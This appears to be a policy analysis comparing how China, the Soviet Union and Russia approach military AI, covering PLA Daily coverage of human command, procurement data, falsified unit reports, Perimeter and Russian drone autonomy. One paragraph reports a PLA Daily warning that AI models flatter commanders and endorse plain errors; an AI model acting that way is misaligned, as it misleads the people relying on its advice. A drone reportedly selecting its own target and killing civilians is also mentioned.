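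Xi's purge of his closest military ally in January 2026 can't have started the PLA's drive for intelligentization, which was under way years earlier. Limited combat experience and competition with the United States are enough to explain that effort. The purge may still change what the PLA does with AI from now on.

### What Chinese officers may read about AI and command

Lim studied how the PLA describes the division of work between commanders and machines. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

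Lim searched the full text of every article for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control, then for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases that mark a particular theme. An article counted as affirming a commander's authority if it used wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No person or trained classifier sorted the articles, so anyone with the same texts and search terms should get the same numbers.

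As Lim acknowledges, this kind of search measures how often writers use certain phrases. It can't easily distinguish articles that lay down Chinese policy from those that describe the American debate in the same words, and it misses writers who make the point in other words. The rise also looks smaller when compared with the growth in writing about AI. Over the same years, articles mentioning AI went from 967 to 2,513 and those linking AI to command roughly tripled, while assertions of the commander's authority grew 3.4 times. Most of the increase therefore came from growth in the number of articles about AI and command. Still, assertions of the commander's authority kept pace with that growth, at a time when increasing enthusiasm for the technology might have pushed them out.

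The writers gave mostly professional reasons. They argued that only a commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Such operational arguments outnumbered appeals to Party control by more than 20 to one, which is consistent with Metcalf's earlier finding that Chinese articles on military AI ethics hardly mentioned the Party. Lim warns against reading much into the ratio. In the PLA, an officer who defends the commander's judgment in operational language may also be defending his profession against political interference.

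*PLA Daily* is an official newspaper that publishes nothing without approval, so it can show which positions the institution has authorised and kept repeating, but not whether officers believe them or units follow them. It has affirmed human command for eight years, which is equally consistent with an army that keeps humans in command and one that finds the phrase convenient.

The same reservation applies to what the newspaper leaves out, where Lim found something odd. Its writers discuss bad data at length. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality or supply of training data, and some warn that a model trained on a skewed sample could direct fire at secondary targets. Writers also discuss false reporting in the ranks. The Chinese phrase for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The commission's disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warned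 against fabricated training results and "false war-preparedness".

Lim tried several combinations of search terms but found no article arguing that officers frightened by a purge may file false reports and that military AI will then learn from those reports. The articles he found dealt with civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering with data, or technical flaws in datasets.

The silence has two possible explanations. Editors may be unable to print an argument that Xi's campaign is corrupting the army's information, even if many officers have thought of it. Or officers may not have seen the connection. Lim says open sources can't show which is true and bases his argument on the milder explanation, that an army can't openly debate or train against a problem its own press may not name. That seems right, though some of the debate could still take place in classified journals and private conversations.

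A more recent article fits the pattern. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a warning in *PLA Daily* that AI models tend to flatter their users, endorsing plain errors and confirming choices a commander has already made. The *PLA Daily* writer blamed the way developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. The military press can evidently discuss AI that flatters commanders, but apparently finds it harder to discuss officers who do the same and whose reports then reach the AI.

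### Software in place of weak officers

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the best-known version of the substitution argument for China. Drawing on thousands of PLA procurement requests, it concludes that Chinese leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Software that anticipates an enemy's moves could make up for the officers' lack of experience. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps", and that relying on them too much could lead it to misread diplomatic and military signals.

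This claim is more modest than Work's, because it concerns software that advises people and predicts a temptation. The procurement requests are good evidence that the PLA wants such tools but weaker evidence of why, since an army that trusted its officers completely would also want software that sorts intelligence faster. Bresnick and his co-authors list several similar systems that the American armed forces buy, including the Maven Smart System.

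Lim thinks the newspaper counts are evidence against substitution. He argues that if the PLA's own writers insist that software can't take over a commander's authority, then Xi is imposing any attempt to replace commanders on an institution that has publicly rejected it. But Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper, so if he wanted a different line, his editors would presumably print one.

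The two accounts may not conflict much in practice. A general who approves whatever the software recommends still has final authority on paper, and *PLA Daily* could go on affirming that authority. This arrangement also suits a ruler who distrusts his officers, because he can punish the general when a strike goes wrong. An observer would need to know how often commanders reject the software's advice to tell whether it is replacing their judgment, and no Chinese source gives that figure.

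Bresnick has also made the opposite case. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an earlier article for a Washington think tank's journal, he wrote that the PLA's centralised decision-making "may inhibit" its use of AI decision-support systems. The two views are compatible, because the PLA could want these systems because its officers are weak and be unable to use them for the same reason. If both are true, China would buy many decision-support systems and get less out of them than it hoped.

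According to Nouwens, PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development but a distant one, and they list political risk, bias, unreliable software, poor data and a shortage of talent among the obstacles. They hope that simulations will train inexperienced troops and generate data for an eventual "command brain". Simulated battles would avoid the problem of frightened officers filing false reports, but the results would still depend on the designers' assumptions about how well Chinese units fight.

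### Command and initiative in the PLA

For *Peace Disease*, a November 2026 CSIS study of how ready the PLA is to fight, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought most other studies dwelt on strengths, and they acknowledge that China has improved "almost across the board". Several of the weaknesses they found bear on AI.

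PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar. The Party sees this arrangement as a strength because it keeps the army under political control. Jones and his co-authors think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat, limit initiative and slow the response. Software that proposes a target in seconds could therefore save very little time, because the commander and commissar may have to agree on the target and a superior may also have to approve it.

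The purges seem to have made officers more cautious. Ma (2026), in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports that the CSIS researchers found the campaign had removed experienced officers and left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on central decisions. One mistake can end a career, and Chinese writers have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* said the PLA's approval system gives commanders little incentive to act on their own.

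Low initiative among officers could push the PLA towards automation or away from it. An officer afraid of blame might welcome software because he can say that he followed its recommendation, or he might refuse to act on the recommendation until someone senior has confirmed it. The CSIS study doesn't test how officers treat AI advice, so it doesn't show which response is more likely. It does make the substitution argument's forecast that leaders will use software to make up for weak commanders look doubtful, if leaders are instead moving more decisions up to headquarters.

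The study's most relevant evidence is its examples of corrupt record-keeping, which include falsified training certificates, invented logistics and maintenance books, and false evaluation reports. An army with such records has unreliable data, whatever the cause. Fear explains only part of the falsification, some of which probably predates the latest purges and comes from greed or laziness. An honest anti-corruption campaign might even reduce it.

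Analysts disagree about how long the damage will last, and Lim summarises the views of three others. Joel Wuthnow expects the disruption to be temporary and sees more danger in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to argue with Xi. Rob Pierce thinks fear of visible failure will lead to scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. Christopher Nye thinks that breaking up officers' informal networks will leave them isolated and Xi badly informed. Wuthnow's forecast is the most favourable to the PLA's AI projects, since better-educated officers should be better at using the tools, though they may not be better at telling Xi that a tool has failed.

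### Which systems bad reporting damages

False reports harm some kinds of military AI much more than others. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues, in general terms and without measurements, that the PLA's AI may be learning from sanitised intelligence and could make China's leaders overconfident about their chances over Taiwan. Lim limits the argument to software that depends on what people write down.

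Suppose ten battalions each report that 90 percent of their vehicles are ready when the true figure is 70 percent. A readiness tool that combines the reports will put the brigade's readiness at 90 percent. Fear pushes every report in the same direction, so adding more reports doesn't help, whereas honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true figure and mostly cancel out. A planning tool that uses the brigade's figure will then recommend an attack the brigade can't carry out. If developers also train the tool on the results of scripted exercises, it will have learned that such attacks usually succeed.

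A target-recognition model works from images, radar returns or sound, so a captain's false report about his fuel stocks does not alter its data.

| Software | Main inputs | Damage from false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | Unit reports on equipment, crews and training | Severe |
| Logistics and maintenance planning | Stock records and repair logs | Severe |
| Selection of officers for promotion | Evaluations by superiors | Severe |
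| War-gaming and operational planning | Readiness figures, exercise results and intelligence | Considerable |
| Target recognition | Images and radar data | Small |
| Undersea tracking | Sonar and other sensor data | Small |

The rows on planning and on officer selection extend Lim's argument. Even the systems in the last two rows are vulnerable, because people still have to test them, and an officer who falsifies evaluation reports can pass a bad target-recognition model as easily as a badly trained crew. Scripted exercises may also produce easy training images, with targets where everyone expects them. Ma reports that observers told the CSIS team that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones, although lack of practice would be enough to explain this.

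Lim raises a problem for the argument that rulers will substitute automation for officers they distrust. The tools that could compensate for those officers are the ones most affected by false reports. Drones and sensor systems are least affected, but they replace pilots and lookouts rather than generals.

A ruler can use automatic monitoring to check what his officers report. Vehicles can transmit their own fuel levels and engine faults, and software can compare a unit's claims with how far its trucks drove. A leader who distrusts his officers has more reason than most to pay for this monitoring, and it would make his AI better. Distrust could therefore lead to more accurate data, as long as the technicians who install the sensors are not also afraid of him.

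### The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

China's AI programmes are too recent for their outcome to be known. An older case is the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which Work cited as a precedent for a fully automated system.

A reconnaissance-strike complex combines sensors that find a target, a command post that evaluates the information, and accurate long-range weapons, all of which armies used to run separately. They would reconnoitre a target before planning the attack and again just before delivering it, by which time a tank unit could have moved. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, a study for the US Army, explains that the complex would remove the need for the final check. Destroying a target should take no longer than six to 10 minutes from when it was found, and in good conditions shells could land two minutes after detection. A commander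 assembled each complex temporarily for a task, so the same radar or missile battery could belong to more than one.

Soviet texts do describe it in language that supports Work. They call it a "unified automated system", and one passage that Vego summarises describes a future in which reconnaissance, control and strike systems are combined into a fully automated whole. But Soviet engineers distinguished an automatic system, which runs without people, from an automated one, in which people and computers share the tasks. Soviet writers defined automated weapons control as a "man-machine system" and matched the flow of information to what its human operators could physically handle. Computers would collect reports, compare options and prepare data so that commanders could decide. Artillery commanders went forward in person so that the most experienced officer would choose the targets.

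Some of the most automated descriptions in the Soviet writings may record what the analysts thought the Americans were building. Vego notes that Soviet writers never referred directly to their own systems. They used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for American ones such as Assault Breaker, the programme whose demonstration had alarmed them in 1977. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter from a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, likewise reports the term as the Soviet name for a new set of NATO capabilities. (FOFA was NATO's plan to attack the second wave of an invading army before it reached the front.)

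Work's claim goes further than this evidence supports. Soviet planners wanted to automate the links between sensors and weapons, and they had good military reasons to, because a target might move within minutes. Their published definitions kept people in the system, but a classified requirement could have been more ambitious than anything the journals printed.

The Soviet Union never fielded the complex as its theorists had imagined it, although Vego had little doubt that it had built less advanced versions. The reasons were mostly shortages of capacity. Soviet manufacturers guaranteed their minicomputers for only 200 hours of error-free work, while East German machines managed about 500 hours and the world standard was between 20,000 and 40,000. Spare parts and repair shops were scarce. Soviet military computer systems reportedly had no links with one another, and broad networks hardly existed.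 Moscow also gave up the SS-23, a new missile meant to replace the inaccurate Scud, under a 1987 arms-control treaty, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

Control mattered as well. Vego describes Soviet battlefield command as highly centralised and rigid. The authorities strictly limited data transfer and the number of computer users, and a few specialists ran the large centres that everyone else depended on. He expected resistance to smaller, more widely distributed machines because they would give their users more independence. This is close to the obstruction argument, though the resistance could have come as much from specialists protecting their position as from Party leaders afraid of the army.

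The career of the complex's most prominent advocate is harder to interpret. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, had pressed the case for advanced conventional weapons. FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation* records that he lost the post in September 1984. The military publishing house nevertheless brought out his next book the following April. The leadership would hardly have printed his ideas seven months later if it had removed him to stop them. It may have objected to his independence or to the cost of what he wanted.

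The Soviet record partly supports both arguments. Leaders who distrusted initiative favoured automation on paper, but the same distrust helped to keep computers out of the hands of the units that needed them. Computer breakdowns mattered more than either effect, and a richer Soviet Union with the same politics might have fielded considerably more automation.

### Perimeter

The Soviet nuclear command system Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", is a harder test of whether an authoritarian government will let machines decide. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, and Perimeter was meant to ensure that the order went out anyway.

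Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, later described how the system operated. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and shock waves, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If there had been explosions and it could not reach the General Staff, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

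On this account, leaders decided whether to activate the system, and the duty officers decided whether to launch. Designers had considered a version that would fire with no one in the bunker, but former officials disagree about how far it got. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch automatically once someone had activated it. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that he and his colleagues had designed an automatic trigger but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, rejected it. Yarynich agrees that the military leadership did not accept the fully automatic version. These are the recollections of a handful of participants, and no published document settles the matter.

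Perimeter still removed many people from the launch process. Its command rockets could send orders straight to the missiles, bypassing the crews in the launch centres, so a retaliatory strike would no longer depend on the obedience of hundreds of junior officers. The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders if other communications failed, but their messages went to crews, who had to carry them out. Bypassing the crews is the part of Perimeter that best fits the substitution argument, because a government that worried about whether its crews would obey, or survive, had replaced them with a radio signal and kept the decision with a small group it could select and watch.

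Distrust of officers may not have been why Soviet leaders built the system, since fear of a surprise attack would have led any government to want guaranteed retaliation. Yarynich also argued that the system made nuclear war by mistake less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain would not have to launch on a doubtful warning. Soviet leaders automated the transmission of a launch order for cases in which there would otherwise have been no order. Even with that motive, and in a political system about as suspicious of its officers as any, they seem not to have let a machine give the order.

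### What would settle the point

For China, the most useful evidence would show who receives the output of decision-support software. If leaders are replacing officers they suspect of disloyalty with software, tenders should be for systems that report to theatre or national headquarters and offer brigades few functions. Systems that give brigade commanders their own options and the authority to act on them would suggest that leaders doubt their officers' competence more than their loyalty. Specifications that require several superiors to approve each recommendation would support the obstruction argument.

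The purges have also created a rough natural experiment, because they hit some parts of the PLA much harder than others. The early investigations concentrated on the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. If distrust drives automation, the most heavily purged services should adopt decision-support tools sooner than the rest, whereas if distrust hinders it, they should buy the tools but use them less. The comparison would have to allow for differences in what the services do, since missile units are easier to automate than infantry.

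Lim's collection of articles could serve as an early warning. If fewer articles affirmed the commander's final decision while writing about AI in command kept growing, that would mean the commission had authorised a change of line. An article that openly blamed bad AI training data on false reports from frightened officers would show that the subject could now be discussed. Nouwens also suggests watching civilian decision-making software in China, because progress there would indicate roughly how soon a military version could follow.

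When Xi fills the commission again, perhaps in 2027, he will have generals he has chosen himself. If the PLA's interest in automated command then falls, distrust was probably part of the motive. If the PLA keeps buying the same systems at the same rate under commanders he trusts, its reasons were more likely the ordinary ones that any large army has.

Checking Work's Soviet example would require papers that Russian archives may still hold. The General Staff's technical requirements for the reconnaissance-strike complex would show which decisions the designers wanted to leave to an operator. The minutes of the decision on Perimeter's automatic trigger would show whether Soviet commanders rejected it because they distrusted the machine or because they wanted to keep the choice themselves.

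## What Chinese procurement shows about the pace of adoption

If China's lack of outside checks lets it adopt military AI faster, the PLA's purchases should show it. A PLA unit that wants software or equipment can publish a request for proposals, which describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. An award notice later names the winner. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have collected thousands of both. These documents are the best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, but they cover only the early stages of the process, before adoption.

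### How CSET reads the requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. To find them, the researchers searched a larger body of procurement documents for keywords and had a language model judge which ones concerned AI. The model also translated the requests into English. The researchers then read a large share of them, checking the Chinese originals.

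The study defines "AI-related" broadly, including chips, autonomous vehicles, and the collection and labelling of data, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. It doesn't break the total down by task, because many requests involve several tasks or give too little detail. It concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most drones and robots to later work.

Classified purchases are missing from the data, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. The requests they studied are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive. Anyone who wants to check a quotation has to ask the researchers.

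### What the PLA asks for, and how soon

The requests are surprisingly specific for an army that treats its AI plans as secret:

- **Command:** a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles.
- **Undersea warfare:** software that identifies submarines from sonar data or helps torpedoes home in on their targets.
- **Space:** algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and notice when it changes.
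- **Influence operations:** a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, along with tools to detect them.
- **Base security:** one order for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

Many requests gave the contractor only three to six months to deliver, and most had small budgets. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying many systems cheaply to learn which ones work, and that this could speed up adoption, though they do not claim that it has. The requests don't show whether suppliers delivered usable systems or whether any unit adopted them.

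In a Foreign Affairs article comparing the two countries more directly, the same researchers wrote that American defence purchasing had long "moved at a glacial pace", according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. They attributed part of China's speed to subsidies and tax breaks for companies that adapt civilian products for military use. A democracy can offer those too, so this advantage doesn't depend on the absence of courts or voters.

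The sample is also biased toward short delivery times because it excludes major weapons and classified projects, which usually take longest. The PLA probably publishes these requests to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry, and those firms often have a product they can adapt quickly. The right comparison would be with the Pentagon's small purchases of commercial technology, but nobody appears to have counted those in the same way.

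After delivery, a unit still has to connect the software to its data, clear it for secure networks and train people to use it, all of which is slow. A study listed in CSET's *Reports* calls the American process for authorising software "a major barrier" to getting secure systems to troops quickly, despite decades of reform. The PLA must have some equivalent, but how long it takes is not public.

The PLA seems quick to ask for new models. In March 2025, about two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. By late October, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public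 Security Systems* counted dozens of such documents over six months.

The fewer-constraints view predicts this quick move from a new model to a purchase. However, DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so trying a model is cheap and requires no reorganisation. The capacity view also predicts speed in such cases, and the Pentagon is seeking similar speed with its 30-day target.

### Who wins the contracts

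Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy that encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy, although officials now use the term less in public. One aim is to bring competition into an industry that a few state conglomerates have long dominated.

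*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) looked for signs of that competition in 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winning organisations and studied the 338 that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. The rest were state-owned enterprises and research institutions.

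Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764 worth $100.8 million, but state-owned enterprises won most of the money, $242.9 million. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for nontraditional vendors and about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. The dollar figures leave out the roughly one-fifth of contracts in each group that had no stated value.

Only state firms used to sell complete military systems to the PLA, but the vendor Sichuan Tengden has now sold it the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. The PLA's Rocket Force has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. A former engineer at a state aircraft institute founded the company, though, and two regional governments invested in it. Many other vendors probably have similar ties, so a company that doesn't call itself state-owned may still depend on the state.

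The award notices list 3,789 different bidders, which suggests wide interest in military work, although American defence-technology executives say that Chinese engineers have no choice about it. McFaul and colleagues give commercial reasons for the interest. A small public contract can lead to unadvertised ones with better margins than civilian work, and registered suppliers receive subsidies. The notices can't show what happens to a company that would prefer to decline when the PLA approaches it.

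Private newcomers still face barriers. State firms remain shielded from competition for major weapons, and many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups. The United States and NATO have set up offices to work with start-ups, so China may be the more restrictive buyer in this respect. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, close to the 63 percent for state firms. These similar rates don't establish that competition is fair, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and leave out all other companies.

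Published contracts have grown in number and value. McFaul and colleagues lack some data for early 2023, so they compare May to December of each year. Awards rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their value rose 12.5 percent to $183.2 million. Contracts with stated values totalled $535.5 million over the two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year, so any large programme for AI weapons must be elsewhere in the budget.

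### The obstacles Chinese experts describe

Chinese specialists are less confident than the requests might suggest. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Those articles repeat several of the same complaints, above all the shortage of data.

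The PLA has not fought a recent war, so it takes some of its data from exercises. Exercises are less intense than combat, and a model trained on them may fail in a real battle. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that officers still recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it, which kept other units from using it. More recent articles propose simulated data, shared ways of measuring, and algorithms that learn from few examples.

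The authors Bresnick reviewed complained that sensors often served only the ship or aircraft carrying them and couldn't send data to a processing centre in real time. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, and long-range communication underwater is close to impossible. Swarms make the problem harder because each drone has to keep exchanging data with the others.

One complaint was that developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without shared standards for data or software. Testing standards were also missing. A drone that passes its own tests can still fail in a swarm, so testers have to check each drone and then the whole swarm, and they cannot test every situation that might arise in a war.

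The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Software meant to make up for these weaknesses still requires officers who can ask it sensible questions and recognise bad answers. One proposal is to lend personnel to large civilian projects that use AI to gain experience. PLA writers also worry about models that generate false information, and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects.

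The table sorts the obstacles. Bresnick identifies those the two armed forces seem to share, though he did not compare the two forces systematically. The middle column and the entries on combat data and officers' skills are inferences.

| Obstacle | Kind | In the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Little combat data | Result of a long peace | Milder, because US forces have fought often |
| Data on paper or hard to find | Bureaucratic | Partly shared |
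| Sensors below the best foreign standard | Technical | Mostly a Chinese problem |
| Slow or jammed communications | Technical | Shared |
| Networks open to cyberattack | Technical | Shared |
| Few common standards | Bureaucratic | Milder, though US forces also struggle to connect their systems |
| Weak testing | Both | Milder, because the law requires realistic trials |
| Officers untrained in AI | Bureaucratic | Probably shared |
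| Opaque, unreliable models | Technical | Shared |

Nearly all these obstacles are capacity limits, and several match the barriers Steckler found in the United States. None comes from a court, a legislature or a reluctant company. Complaints about missing standards also support the capacity view over the different-constraints view.

The journals may give a distorted picture, though. An officer can publish an article about data formats far more safely than one accusing his superiors of keeping units apart. Bresnick allowed for this caution by treating a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it. Some authors also have a reason to exaggerate weakness. The most detailed criticism of Chinese sensors came from a vice chairman of the sensor industry's alliance, who wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

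### American chips

Since October 2022, US export controls have limited China's capacity by restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips. Xi can't waive these controls as he could a Chinese rule.

Chinese military units still request advanced American chips despite export controls. In an April 2026 post, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which the controls cover, for research that used DeepSeek and Qwen models to simulate how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours of supercomputing from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would let the unit use American hardware without buying it.

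These requests are evidence against Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China's armed forces "simply can't rely" on American chips. But the requests show only demand, and McFaul and Bresnick cannot say how many chips the PLA obtained. Many other requests require domestic technology, a constraint that Beijing places on its own army. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei but could not verify all the tenders.

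The controls probably affect some kinds of military AI much more than others. Sixteen H100s are far too few to train a leading language model but enough to adapt and run an existing one. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small processor on board. The larger effect is indirect, because the PLA gets its best language models from commercial laboratories, many of which trained them on American-designed chips. Controls that slow the laboratories therefore also slow the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick use this argument to support tighter controls. Washington loosened them in at least one respect in December 2025, when it opened a licensing route for exports of Nvidia's H200.

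Whatever their size, these effects bear on whether autocracies face fewer constraints overall. American forces are far freer to refuse a chip than Chinese forces are to buy it.

### What units seem to use

Evidence of regular use is strongest in logistics. Wang and colleagues found reports of army, navy and air force units across China using AI to manage warehouses, with some units moving towards full automation. Many other reports described AI in military education and simulated training. But they found no evidence that the PLA uses AI to speed up decisions in combat or coordinate groups of autonomous weapons. PLA publications discussed these uses only as concepts.

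The contrast fits the capacity view, because an army can adopt new warehouse software without changing how it fights. Secrecy could also explain the contrast. Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as military logistics, so they might never report on a targeting system in daily use.

Later evidence of adoption is thin. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software with which one person can control more than 200 drones, but no ordinary unit took part in the reported work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes uncrewed vehicles at the September 2025 parade, but displaying them there doesn't show that units use them. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the company DataExa has sold Tianji, a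 military language model for tasks such as planning missions and allocating forces, since 2023. It also reports one PLA user, which is far from general adoption.

By comparison, American forces used the Maven Smart System throughout the 2026 campaign against Iran. The United States therefore has a better-documented record than China of regularly using AI in targeting, though only the United States was at war.

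China's political system does seem to speed up some changes. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the PLA's Strategic Support Force and created an Information Support Force to run the military's networks, whereas Hegseth needs legislation for his Autonomous Warfare Command. But creating a new headquarters doesn't make radios harder to jam or put paper records into a database, and articles in the journals still described weak communications a year later.

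### What would settle the point

Repeat orders would be the clearest sign of adoption. If a prototype works, the PLA should buy more for several units and then pay for maintenance, training and updates. CSET could match the requests from 2023 and 2024 with later contracts for the same systems. Many follow-on orders for targeting software would suggest that quick experiments lead to quick adoption. If the PLA instead kept ordering new prototypes but rarely bought more of them, that would suggest its projects stall after the experimental stage. Classified orders would complicate the comparison, because a successful project might disappear from public view.

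A fair comparison of speed would need an American count that uses CSET's definition of "AI-related" and covers purchases of similar size. It would also need to measure the time from request to award, delivery and routine use. If both countries take about the same time to buy and adopt small commercial systems, the popular contrast between Chinese speed and American delay mostly reflects the difference between software and major weapons.

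Wang and colleagues suggest tracking exercises to see how often ideas from the journals reach the field, which the documents can't show. Footage of ordinary brigades using the same decision software in repeated exercises would be much better evidence of adoption than a university's drone test. Lending personnel to civilian AI projects would also be a sign that the PLA was addressing its skills shortage.

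Award notices that name the hardware would be better evidence about chips than requests are. If PLA laboratories keep requesting Nvidia chips while Huawei's improve, export controls probably still hinder them. If the requests stop without any change in American policy, Chinese substitutes have probably become good enough for the army's purposes.

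## Russia: few legal limits, limited state capacity

By late 2026, Russia had become good at putting simple AI into cheap drones, one of which Ukraine says picked its own target and killed three civilians. It was much worse at software that connects units to one another, although no court or legislature blocked that work. Russia has fewer accountability limits than almost any other large military power, and its war supplies combat data every day, which Chinese military researchers complain of lacking. On the fewer-constraints view, Russia should therefore be among the leaders in military AI.

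### What Russia's rules allow

Russia votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans on AI weapons. It called talks on "rules of behaviour" premature and objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it thinks the phrase only politicises the discussion. It also argued that AI weapons can reduce harm from an operator's errors, state of mind and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". The submission comes closer than most official documents to Work's idea that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link.

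In 2022 Russia adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. The submission cites the concept as part of Russia's compliance with the law of war but describes no duty that the concept places on designers or commanders. Officials sounded strict at the time. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) described keeping a human in the loop as the defence ministry's guiding approach. Alexander Osadchuk, who ran the ministry's innovation directorate, said in August 2023 that AI would never have the right to use weapons, according to the state news agency TASS.

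The position Russia gave the UN two years later is looser. Under it, the official who orders a weapon's use is responsible for that use, but each state may choose its own form of human control, which need not be direct. Limits on the type of target, the area or the length of the mission would count as human control, and so would realistic testing. The most demanding condition is that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

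Civilian law will add few limits on military AI. The draft AI law that Russia published in March 2026 exempts defence and security, as Kateryna Bondar explains in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Civilian developers would have to build and train their systems inside Russia, and the security services would help certify those systems. China similarly combines strict civilian rules with a military exemption. A presidential commission created in February 2026 oversees Russia's AI policy, and its members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service.

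There is no public case of a Russian court, legislator or company blocking a military AI system. Companies have some influence. An association of technology firms co-wrote the government's 2025 draft plan for regulating AI, but the firms used that role to seek data and reduced liability. The army's loudest domestic critics are pro-war bloggers, who complain when officials get in the way of soldiers, so their outside pressure is for more weapons sooner.

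### Computing power, chips, people and money

Russia's national AI strategy sets a target of one exaflop of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that at the low precision suited to AI, and about 15,000 at the higher precision that scientists use. Leading American laboratories have hundreds of thousands of these chips, so Russia would be far behind even if it met the target. The strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as their rival. Russian developers instead adapt models that others have published, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

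As with export controls on China, the shortage does less harm to the small networks on drones than to large language models, which planning software needs. Bondar reports in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* that the Russian military rates image and audio analysis between six and nine on the nine-point scale engineers use for a technology's maturity, and text analysis between one and three.

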